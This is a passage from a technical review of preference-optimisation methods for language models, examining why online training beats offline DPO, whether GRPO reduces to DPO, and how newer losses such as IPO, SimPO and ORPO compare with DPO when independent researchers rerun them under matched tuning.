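| Possible reason for the online advantage | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Better regularisation toward the reference | Use the same regulariser online and offline | The gap remained |
| Extra samples make optimisation easier | Nearly triple the data for online DPO with new prompts | Almost no improvement |
| Reward models make better use of varied data | Use only pairs generated by the fine-tuned model | Online training still improved the offline DPO policy |
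| Reward models generalise better to new responses | Compare reward models with DPO's implicit rewards | They did, but they were also more accurate on familiar data |

The regularisation test is weaker than it looks, because the same DPO loss restrains a policy more effectively when the training pairs contain that policy's own responses. Swamy and colleagues accept that their tests do not conclusively rule out these factors.

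They favour the explanation that judging a summary is easier than writing one. A reward model can then learn a simple rule from a limited number of pairs, even if its network could express much more complicated ones. Reinforcement learning only has to search among policies that are optimal for simple rules, while DPO searches among all the policies its network can represent. In support of this, a reward model much smaller than the policy chose among responses almost as well as one the same size as the policy.

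If this is correct, the online advantage should disappear when judging is as hard as writing. Swamy and colleagues tested this by limiting summaries to two words, and online training improved the win rate by only about 1 percentage point. They also replaced the reward with ROUGE-L, which measures word overlap with a human-written summary. Online training then gave no improvement, while another pass of offline DPO helped slightly.

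Both results fit the prediction, but there are other explanations. Far fewer two-word summaries are possible, so a fixed dataset covers them better. And a reward model that is not given the human-written summary may predict ROUGE-L badly, in which case its labels would not help any training method.

### Is GRPO secretly DPO?

Wu, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *It Takes Two*, argue that GRPO and DPO are fundamentally the same. Their proof covers binary rewards, such as whether an answer is correct, and leaves out GRPO's KL penalty. Suppose a proportion $p$ of the responses in a group are correct. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides by the standard deviation. If one also ignores the clipping that limits large updates, the gradient is

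$$\sqrt{p(1-p)}\;\big(\bar g^{+} - \bar g^{-}\big)$$

where $\bar g^{+}$ and $\bar g^{-}$ are the average gradients of log-probability for correct and incorrect responses. DPO's gradient for a pair has the same form, with the strength $\beta\,\sigma(-\beta h)$ given earlier. *Agentic Multi-Turn Reasoning* (2026) has a theorem to the same effect, that without clipping the two gradients are the same "up to positive weighting".

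GRPO and DPO can push every pair of responses in the same direction and still end at different policies, because they weight the pairs differently. GRPO's weight depends on how often the model succeeds at a prompt, while DPO's depends on how far training has already moved the pair.

The missing KL penalty also matters. With beta at 1 and a reward of 1 for a correct answer, the optimum of the RLHF objective multiplies the odds of a correct answer by 2.7, but DPO has no finite optimum on the same checker's one-sided labels. The proofs show that the updates share a form, which is a weaker result than sharing an optimum.

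Wu and colleagues also tested the idea by reducing GRPO's group size to two responses. This version kept 98.1% of the performance of GRPO with 16 responses, while generating one-eighth as many responses and taking 21% of the training time. A pair is useful only if exactly one answer is correct, which happens half the time when the model's success rate is 50% and 18% of the time when it is 10%. The result shows that GRPO can work well with only pairwise contrasts, but not that offline DPO would do as well, because both versions of GRPO generate fresh responses.

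Lanchantin and colleagues' comparison fits this narrower reading. GRPO and online DPO scored almost the same in mathematics, while offline DPO scored about 4 points lower than GRPO. Averaging the DPO loss over every pairing of a correct and an incorrect response made no substantial difference, nor did combining that loss with GRPO's.

### Which assumption fails?

If DPO and RLHF give different results, at least one of the equivalence theorem's assumptions must be false for those models, but this doesn't invalidate the proof. The Bradley-Terry model is an unlikely cause of the difference, because a poor fit would affect both methods in the same way. Poor tuning can explain individual results, such as PPO doing worse than DPO in the original experiments, but not a gap that remains when both runs use the same loss and settings.

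On this evidence, the assumption most likely at fault is that a fixed set of comparisons determines the whole policy. Real datasets leave most responses unconstrained, as the coverage theorems imply, and DPO nearly matched reinforcement learning once its pairs came from recent versions of the policy. Lanchantin and colleagues' offline runs already had labels from the same reward model or answer checker, so access to a simple judge was not enough for offline DPO to match reinforcement learning.

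Tang and colleagues' shuffled data suggest that a second assumption also fails, at least for small models. Training on the shuffled pairs used the same responses and preference-model labels as online training, but did worse. If training reached a unique minimum of the loss, the order of the pairs would make no difference. Either the runs stopped too early, or the loss had several minima and the order affected which one they approached. When Tang and colleagues increased the policy from 770 million to 11 billion parameters, training on the shuffled pairs came much closer to online training on two of three tasks. The gap for the original offline data shrank more slowly, so for larger models the responses missing from that data are probably the bigger problem.

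## Do newer losses beat DPO when other people rerun them?

When other researchers tune every method carefully, the newer losses usually score within a point or two of DPO, and some score well below it. The papers that introduced new losses often reported larger gains. *SimPER* (Xiao, Yuan et al., 2025), for example, reported a gain of up to 5.7 points on AlpacaEval 2 over the best existing methods. Part of the difference comes from how researchers treat the baseline.

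### How a baseline loses ground

Ahrabian, Lin and colleagues (2024) write in *A Practical Analysis of Human Alignment with \*PO* that researchers commonly tune their new method, then compare it with a baseline run at fixed default settings.

A milder version of the problem is tuning the baseline over fewer settings than the new method. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) tried three values of beta for DPO, but 15 combinations for its new method, N-DPO (three values of beta and five of a second coefficient). If all the settings were equally good and scores had a standard deviation of 1.24 points, which the Olmo 3 team measured for repeated AlpacaEval tests, the best of 15 runs would beat the best of three by about 1.1 points on average.

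Other papers copy baseline scores instead of rerunning the methods, so their comparisons depend on someone else's tuning and evaluation. *Principled Data Selection for Alignment* (2025) took most of the scores in one comparison from the SimPO paper, although it also reran SimPO and another method with several learning rates.

DPO is easy to undertune. It came out in May 2023, but Lambert recalls in *Lecture 6* that people took until about the autumn to find data and settings that made it work. The best settings also vary widely between tasks. Gorbatovski and colleagues found that DPO did best with a beta of 0.003 when they trained Llama 3.1 8B on general instructions, and with 0.1 when they trained Qwen 2.5 7B on mathematics. SimPO's best values in the same two cases were 1 and 20.

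Errors in the code can also distort a ranking. Hugging Face published an early comparison of DPO, IPO and KTO, and a frequently repeated story is that a mistake in its library's IPO loss changed the order. Argilla partly supports this in its tutorial series *RLHF and alternatives*, warning that a discrepancy meant IPO users had to install the library's development version. The series does not identify the error or give corrected scores, so the change in ranking is less certain than the existence of a problem.

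A small choice in the code, such as whether to sum or average token log-probabilities, could easily have such an effect. In *Averaging log-likelihoods in direct alignment*, Grinsztajn and colleagues (2024) point out that the log-likelihood of a response depends on its length, while supervised training usually averages over tokens. With beta at 0.1, IPO's target is a rise of 5 in each pair's log-ratio. If both responses have 200 tokens, summing requires an average change of only 0.025 per token. Averaging requires a change of 5 per token, which multiplies the ratio of typical token probabilities by 148. Gorbatovski and colleagues used sums, and their best beta for IPO on Llama 3.1 8B was 0.001, so a run with sums and a beta of 0.1 would have made IPO look weak.

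### Eight losses under one protocol

Gorbatovski and colleagues trained every method themselves, and their project used about 651 GPU-days. Four of their eight losses are pairwise: DPO, IPO, SimPO and Odds Ratio Preference Optimization (ORPO). ORPO replaces the ratio to a reference policy with the odds $p/(1-p)$, where $p$ is the length-normalised probability of a response. The other four are pointwise. ASFT uses the same odds as ORPO, while Cal-DPO, Noise Contrastive Alignment (NCA) and APO-Zero use DPO's log ratio. Gorbatovski and colleagues class Cal-DPO as pointwise because it has two separate penalties, although it also contains a pairwise term.

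The table gives each method's best result. The first three score columns are for Llama 3.1 8B trained on UltraFeedback, and the last is Qwen 2.5 14B's average over six mathematics tests.

| Loss | Type | AlpacaEval 2, length-corrected | AlpacaEval 2, uncorrected | Arena-Hard | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Pairwise | 26.8% | 23.7% | 19.0% | 32.8% |
| IPO | Pairwise | 28.2% | 24.4% | 19.1% | 32.3% |
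| SimPO | Pairwise | 27.7% | 25.6% | 21.5% | 31.5% |
| ORPO | Pairwise | 28.3% | 28.6% | 20.9% | 32.8% |
| APO-Zero | Pointwise | 23.2% | 19.0% | 17.3% | 30.8% |
| NCA | Pointwise | 23.2% | 18.7% | 15.1% | 30.8% |
| Cal-DPO | Pointwise | 23.2% | 18.9% | 15.2% | 31.0% |
| ASFT | Pointwise | 20.8% | 16.3% | 13.5% | 30.8% |

Gorbatovski and colleagues conclude that after tuning, all the methods perform "similarly or worse than DPO". Yet DPO came last among the pairwise losses in all three columns of the Llama results. Most of the gaps are too small to mean much. For example, IPO's lead of 1.4 points on length-corrected AlpacaEval is 1.2 standard errors, and the confidence intervals for DPO and SimPO overlap on Arena-Hard.

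The exception is ORPO's lead of 4.9 points on uncorrected AlpacaEval, which is about 2.7 standard errors. One gap of that size among seven rivals and several benchmarks is weak evidence, and most of the gap disappears after correcting for length. ORPO's best run may also have been lucky, since its three best settings averaged 25.7%, compared with 26.2% for DPO, 27.0% for SimPO and 27.1% for IPO. The pairwise losses can therefore fairly be called "similar", but the table does not show that DPO is the best of them.

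The ORPO in the table also differs from the published method, which starts from a base model and combines supervised and preference training in one stage. In a separate test on Llama 3.1 8B, the published version scored 14.8% on length-corrected AlpacaEval, compared with 24.1% for ORPO's preference loss after a separate supervised stage and 23.4% for DPO. The published method's main practical attraction is that it needs no separate fine-tuning stage, but skipping that stage lowered ORPO's score by 9.3 points. In the main experiment, adding and tuning a beta gained ORPO another 3.5 points.

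At 8 billion parameters, the planned hyperparameter grid gave SimPO seven runs, all at one learning rate, while DPO had 18 and NCA had 36. The smaller search may have lowered SimPO's score, but too few runs cannot explain why NCA did worse than DPO. Gorbatovski and colleagues also reported each method's highest AlpacaEval score from its own search, which favours methods with more runs.

Answers to mathematics problems can be scored without a language model as judge. DPO had the highest average at both model sizes, scoring 30.2% at 7 billion parameters and 32.8% at 14 billion, though ORPO was only 0.01 points behind at the larger size. The averages cover four random seeds, but scores varied across seeds even for the base model, which received no further training. The seeds must therefore have changed how the models sampled their answers, so the spread does not measure how much a second training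 run would differ.

The pairwise losses may tie partly because their best settings make them nearly the same loss. With DPO's best beta of 0.003, a pair still has 93% of its starting weight after its log-ratio has risen by 50. IPO's best beta of 0.001 sets a target of 500, so after the same rise its gradient is still at 90% of its starting value. Both losses therefore push the two responses apart at an almost constant rate over this range. The difference between their optima would begin to matter only if training moved pairs several times further.

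### Pairwise and pointwise losses

All four pairwise losses beat all four pointwise ones in every column of the table. Gorbatovski and colleagues checked this pattern for the Llama models with a permutation test. Of the 70 ways to divide the eight methods into two groups of four, the division into pairwise and pointwise gave the largest gap for the 8-billion-parameter model on AlpacaEval with and without length correction, on Arena-Hard and on MT-Bench, another judged benchmark. The p-value of 1/70, or 0.014, is the lowest this test can produce.

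Perfect separation also occurred with Llama 3.2 3B on two of the four measures, uncorrected AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, but the gaps were only about 1.5 points, compared with 7.4 and 4.9 points at 8 billion parameters. On MT-Bench, the 3-billion-parameter groups were practically equal (p = 0.44). All four measures come from the same trained models, so their results are not independent.

Comparing losses that use the same score better isolates the effect of making a loss pairwise rather than pointwise. ORPO, which is pairwise, and ASFT, which is pointwise, both use odds, and ORPO led by 7.4 points on length-corrected AlpacaEval. Gorbatovski and colleagues also built a pairwise and a pointwise loss from the score in AlphaPO, a later method. The pairwise version led in mathematics by 0.2 points at 7 billion parameters and by 2.4 points at 14 billion.

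Gorbatovski and colleagues base their explanation on the invariance discussed earlier. Adding the same offset to both responses' scores usually changes a pointwise loss but never a pairwise one. Suppose both responses to a prompt have a score of 2 and beta is 1. ASFT then pushes the rejected response down with a strength of 0.88 and the chosen one up with a strength of 0.12, which lowers their average score as well as separating them. Gorbatovski and colleagues argue that a pointwise loss uses some of the model's limited capacity to remove such offsets instead of ranking the responses.

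Gorbatovski and colleagues compared pairwise and pointwise losses on artificial data, using networks with one to eight hidden units and 1,000 random seeds. Without offsets, the two kinds of loss were equally accurate. With offsets, they were hard to tell apart in the smallest network, the pairwise losses were more accurate at three hidden units, and the gap closed again beyond four. The researchers compare these three cases, in order, to Llama 3B on general instructions, Llama 8B on the same data, and Llama 3B on the easier task of summarisation. On summarisation, the pointwise APO-Zero had the highest win rate, 92.6%, against 91.2% for DPO.

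The experiment shows that the mechanism can work, but its network sizes were matched to language models after the results were known. The mechanism also looks weak at the best settings found in the search. NCA's best beta was 0.0003. If both responses had lost 300 in log-probability, NCA's push to raise them together would be only about 9% as strong as its push to separate them. Apart from that push, its updates would closely resemble DPO's, so offsets may not account for a 3.6-point gap on AlpacaEval.

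Performance does not depend only on whether a loss is pairwise or pointwise. A pairwise loss with a score based on forward KL divergence averaged 28.4% in mathematics at 14 billion parameters, below all four pointwise losses in the table. SimPER is pointwise, since it has separate terms for the chosen and rejected responses, yet it reportedly beats SimPO, a pairwise loss. Gorbatovski and colleagues did not include SimPER, so this result has not yet been tested under the same protocol.

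### Twenty losses on grade-school mathematics

Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, compared more losses on a narrower task. Li trained Qwen 2.5 1.5B with DPO and 19 alternatives, using five seeds for each. The training pairs came from a model's own attempts at GSM8K problems, and the test also used GSM8K. Li set the significance threshold at 0.0026 to account for the 19 comparisons.

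| Loss | Accuracy | Difference from DPO | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| ORPO | 53.9% | +4.1 | 0.013 |
| DPOP | 53.6% | +3.9 | 0.019 |
| IPO | 52.4% | +2.6 | 0.061 |
| Cal-DPO | 52.2% | +2.4 | 0.093 |
| KTO | 50.5% | +0.7 | 0.62 |
| DPO | 49.8% | n/a | n/a |
| SimPO | 38.2% | −11.5 | below 0.0001 |

No alternative was significantly better than DPO, and SimPO was significantly worse. Li takes this as strong evidence that changing the loss brings negligible gains, but the study was unlikely to detect modest ones. Li reports 80% power to detect an effect of 0.8 standard deviations, but with five runs per method, a t-test has only about a 20% chance of detecting one, even without the correction for multiple comparisons. With the correction, a method would have to beat DPO by nearly 8 points to have an 80% chance of a significant result.

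The settings are an even bigger problem for SimPO. Li writes that each method ran with its published defaults, but SimPO ran with a beta of 0.1 and a margin $\gamma$ of 0.5. *SimPO* (2024) searched betas of 2.0 to 2.5 and margins of 0.3 to 1.6, and stresses that tuning is crucial. The ratio $\gamma/\beta$ determines how much more likely the chosen response's typical token must be than the rejected response's to meet the margin. The ratio was at most 0.8 in that search, which requires the token to be about 2.2 times as likely, but it was 5 in Li's runs, which requires 148 times. Gorbatovski and colleagues, who also trained Qwen 2.5 models on mathematics, found that SimPO worked best with a beta of 20. Li's result therefore shows that SimPO fails badly at the wrong settings, but it is weak evidence about how SimPO compares with DPO when both are tuned.

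Li also discovered midway that many of the seeds had no effect because of a bug in the software that shuffles the training data. Runs with different seeds saw the same examples in the same order, and 12 of the 20 losses ended with the same training loss for all five seeds. For each of these losses, accuracy should also have been identical across seeds, because the models answered without random sampling, yet Li reports a nonzero standard deviation for every loss. Li does not explain the contradiction, which makes the p-values hard to trust.

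After fixing the bug, Li retrained five methods with three seeds each. Supervised fine-tuning on correct solutions reached 54.4%, IPO 52.2%, KTO 51.2%, DPO 49.1% and SimPO 38.7%. Every IPO run beat every DPO run. This is better evidence of IPO's advantage over DPO than the larger comparison offers, but it covers only one setting of beta.

The ranking changed with model size. On Qwen 2.5 7B, SimPO scored highest at 85.8%, followed by DPO at 83.9%, IPO at 81.4% and KTO at 80.2%. Li calls this a complete inversion, but the runs predate the fix and amount to one training run per method. GSM8K has 1,319 test problems, so sampling error alone could produce the 2-point gap between SimPO and DPO. These runs also trained a small adapter, while the main runs on smaller models trained every weight. Li found little difference between the two approaches at 3 billion parameters and could not test full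 training at 7 billion.

SimPO's lead also depends on how the software extracts answers. The strict scores above count an answer only if it appears in the required format. With more flexible extraction, DPO scored 85.0% and SimPO 81.0%. An answer that passes the strict test would normally pass the flexible one too, so SimPO's drop under flexible extraction suggests that the model often kept writing after its answer and the software picked up a later number. Li instead attributes SimPO's strict score to good formatting.

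### Best settings and typical settings

Most developers cannot afford dozens of training runs, so a method that works well at ordinary settings may be more useful than one whose best result is slightly higher. Ahrabian and colleagues studied this with Phi-3 Medium, using about 86,000 GPU-hours. They compared DPO, SimPO and LN-DPO, their own version of DPO, which divides each log ratio by the response's length. They trained the models on one safety and helpfulness dataset, tested them on prompts from another, and scored the answers with a reward model.

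Ahrabian and colleagues found that the three methods performed similarly at their best settings. SimPO's answers beat DPO's 51.1% of the time and lost 47.5% of the time, while using 23% fewer tokens. When they instead compared models at the 75th percentile of each method's results, DPO beat SimPO only 44.3% of the time. Many DPO runs had failed to improve on the starting model.

This supports SimPO's reputation for robustness, but the result depends on which settings are compared. DPO's beta ranged from 0.01 to 0.5, a factor of 50, while SimPO's ranged from 1.0 to 2.5. A wider range includes more bad settings. Ahrabian and colleagues say they extended each range until performance levelled off or became extremely variable, which reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. In their own tests, Xiao and colleagues found that SimPO was highly sensitive to its margin and that the best margin differed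 between models.

Two broader surveys provide less evidence than their size suggests. In *Insights into Alignment*, Saeidi, Verma and colleagues (2025) tested DPO and its variants on 13 benchmarks and found that the methods improved mathematical problem-solving but helped little with complex reasoning. They also found that small subsets of the data were often nearly as good as the full set. Li criticises the study for not repeating runs with different seeds or correcting for multiple comparisons. Li also describes a 2025 study by Spangher and colleagues that covered 17 algorithms in 3,500 runs, far more than any other comparison. All the runs used one model size, so the study could not show whether the ranking changes with scale.

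### What the benchmarks create and hide

The judge in AlpacaEval 2 compares each answer with a stored one from another model. Correcting the scores for length matters when comparing losses because models trained with some losses write longer answers. In the results of Gorbatovski and colleagues, the correction raised DPO's score by 3.1 points and lowered ORPO's by 0.3, reducing ORPO's lead from 4.9 points to 1.4.

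How a model generates its answers also affects its score. Meng, Xia and Chen, who devised SimPO, used a sampling temperature of 0.7 for one group of Mistral models, 0.5 for another and 0.9 for Llama 3. They took the first two from existing recipes. If a later paper copies their scores but samples its own models differently, its comparison mixes the effect of the loss with the effect of sampling.

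A benchmark that is too easy or too hard can also hide differences between losses. On summarisation, seven of the eight losses had win rates between 90.2% and 92.6% on 500 prompts, with a standard error of about 1.3 points for each score. At the other extreme, all eight versions of Llama 3B scored between 10.3% and 11.4% on length-corrected AlpacaEval. The losses may still differ on tasks of intermediate difficulty.

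Checking answers automatically avoids a judge's preferences, but the answer's format can still affect the score. Before Li trained it, Qwen 2.5 3B scored 10.7% on GSM8K under strict scoring and 62.9% under flexible scoring. Supervised fine-tuning raised the strict score to 18.0% but lowered the flexible score to 44.3%, and DPO had much the same effect. Training therefore looks like an improvement under strict scoring, even though the model was finding fewer correct answers.

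The ranking of methods in Li's experiments also depended on the test. For the 1.5-billion-parameter models, the gap between the best and worst of five methods was 19.3 points on GSM8K, where SimPO came last. On MATH, a harder set of problems, the gap was 0.5 points and SimPO came second. On three tests of general reasoning, no method changed the untrained model's average by more than 0.3 points.

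### Did a theorem predict the result?

The table compares each loss with DPO in three of these experiments. The first two columns of results come from Gorbatovski and colleagues, and the last comes from Li.

| Loss | Theoretical claim | AlpacaEval 2, length-corrected (8B) | Mathematics (14B) | GSM8K (1.5B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IPO | Optimum stays finite when annotators are unanimous | +1.4 | −0.5 | +2.6 |
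| KTO | Gives little weight to labels that look like mistakes | not tested | not tested | +0.7 |
| Cal-DPO | Gives implicit rewards an absolute scale | −3.6 | −1.8 | +2.4 |
| SimPO | None when published | +0.8 | −1.3 | −11.5 |
| ORPO | Not derived from the RLHF objective | +1.4 | 0.0 | +4.1 |

IPO's inventors tested it on problems with only three or four responses, so there were no language-model results to repeat. In later tests, IPO did slightly better than DPO in conversation and, with small models, on GSM8K, but slightly worse on mathematics with larger models. These results are not evidence that IPO's finite optimum caused the differences.

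KTO's inventors reported that it beat DPO by 13.5 points on GSM8K after training on general preference data. Li found that KTO led by 0.7 points at 1.5 billion parameters (2.1 in the repaired runs) and trailed by 3.6 at 7 billion. Li used mathematics problems, so this is not an exact replication, but the large advantage did not recur. Li also did not test KTO's most practical feature, its ability to learn from single responses instead of pairs.

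After a full search, Cal-DPO scored lower than DPO on AlpacaEval and in mathematics, and nearly tied with it on summarisation (91.4% to 91.2%). Its lead on GSM8K came from unstable training. Li reports that Cal-DPO's final training losses were between 10 and 45, while DPO's loss starts at 0.69. SimPO matched DPO in conversation after tuning and scored slightly lower in mathematics.

ORPO has the best record in the table, although it isn't derived from the objective that the other proofs concern. Its success on GSM8K may have little to do with preferences, because it includes supervised training on the chosen responses, and supervised fine-tuning alone did at least as well in Li's repaired runs.

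EXO and robust DPO, two losses with more distinctive guarantees, have hardly been tested. Li reports results under both names, with EXO scoring 2.2 points below DPO and robust DPO 1.1 points above it. But Li describes EXO as an exponentiated-gradient method and robust DPO as distributionally robust. Neither description fits the losses that Ji and colleagues and Chowdhury and colleagues derived, so Li may have tested different methods under the same names.

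Across these results, having a theorem did not predict whether a loss would beat DPO. However, the experiments rarely created the conditions that the theorems describe. A test of robust DPO would need to flip a known share of the labels, and a test of IPO would need to vary how often annotators agree and train long enough for IPO and DPO to reach different optima. General benchmarks can show developers whether these conditions matter in ordinary use, but they cannot show that the predicted effect is absent.

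The mathematical property that best matches the rankings is that pairwise losses don't change when both responses' scores shift by the same amount. This property follows in one line from the form of the loss, and DPO had it from the beginning.

### The case that some gains are real

None of these studies rules out an improvement of one to three points from the newer losses. IPO, SimPO and ORPO all beat DPO on every AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard measure at 8 billion parameters, and IPO won all of Li's repaired comparisons at 1.5 billion. If a developer could gain two points by changing one line of code, the change would be worth making.

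Length normalisation is the most plausible source of a real gain. SimPO and ORPO both use it, and they had the two highest Arena-Hard scores in the comparison by Gorbatovski and colleagues. In experiments by Ahrabian and colleagues, adding it to DPO reduced the average answer length by 16% and the KL divergence from the starting model by 26%, with almost no change in the reward model's score. It is not enough by itself, since ASFT also uses it and came last on every measure for Llama 8B. Length normalisation also didn't help in mathematics.

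For some developers, a newer loss is the better choice even if it only matches DPO on benchmarks. SimPO and ORPO save memory because they need no reference model during training, and KTO can use data that DPO cannot.

The gap between pairwise and pointwise losses grew with model size for both Llama and Qwen, so other differences might also appear in models larger than the 14 billion parameters tested here. Li's reversal at 7 billion parameters is too fragile to show that they do. Testing this would require a full search for every loss at the larger size, with several training seeds for each winner.
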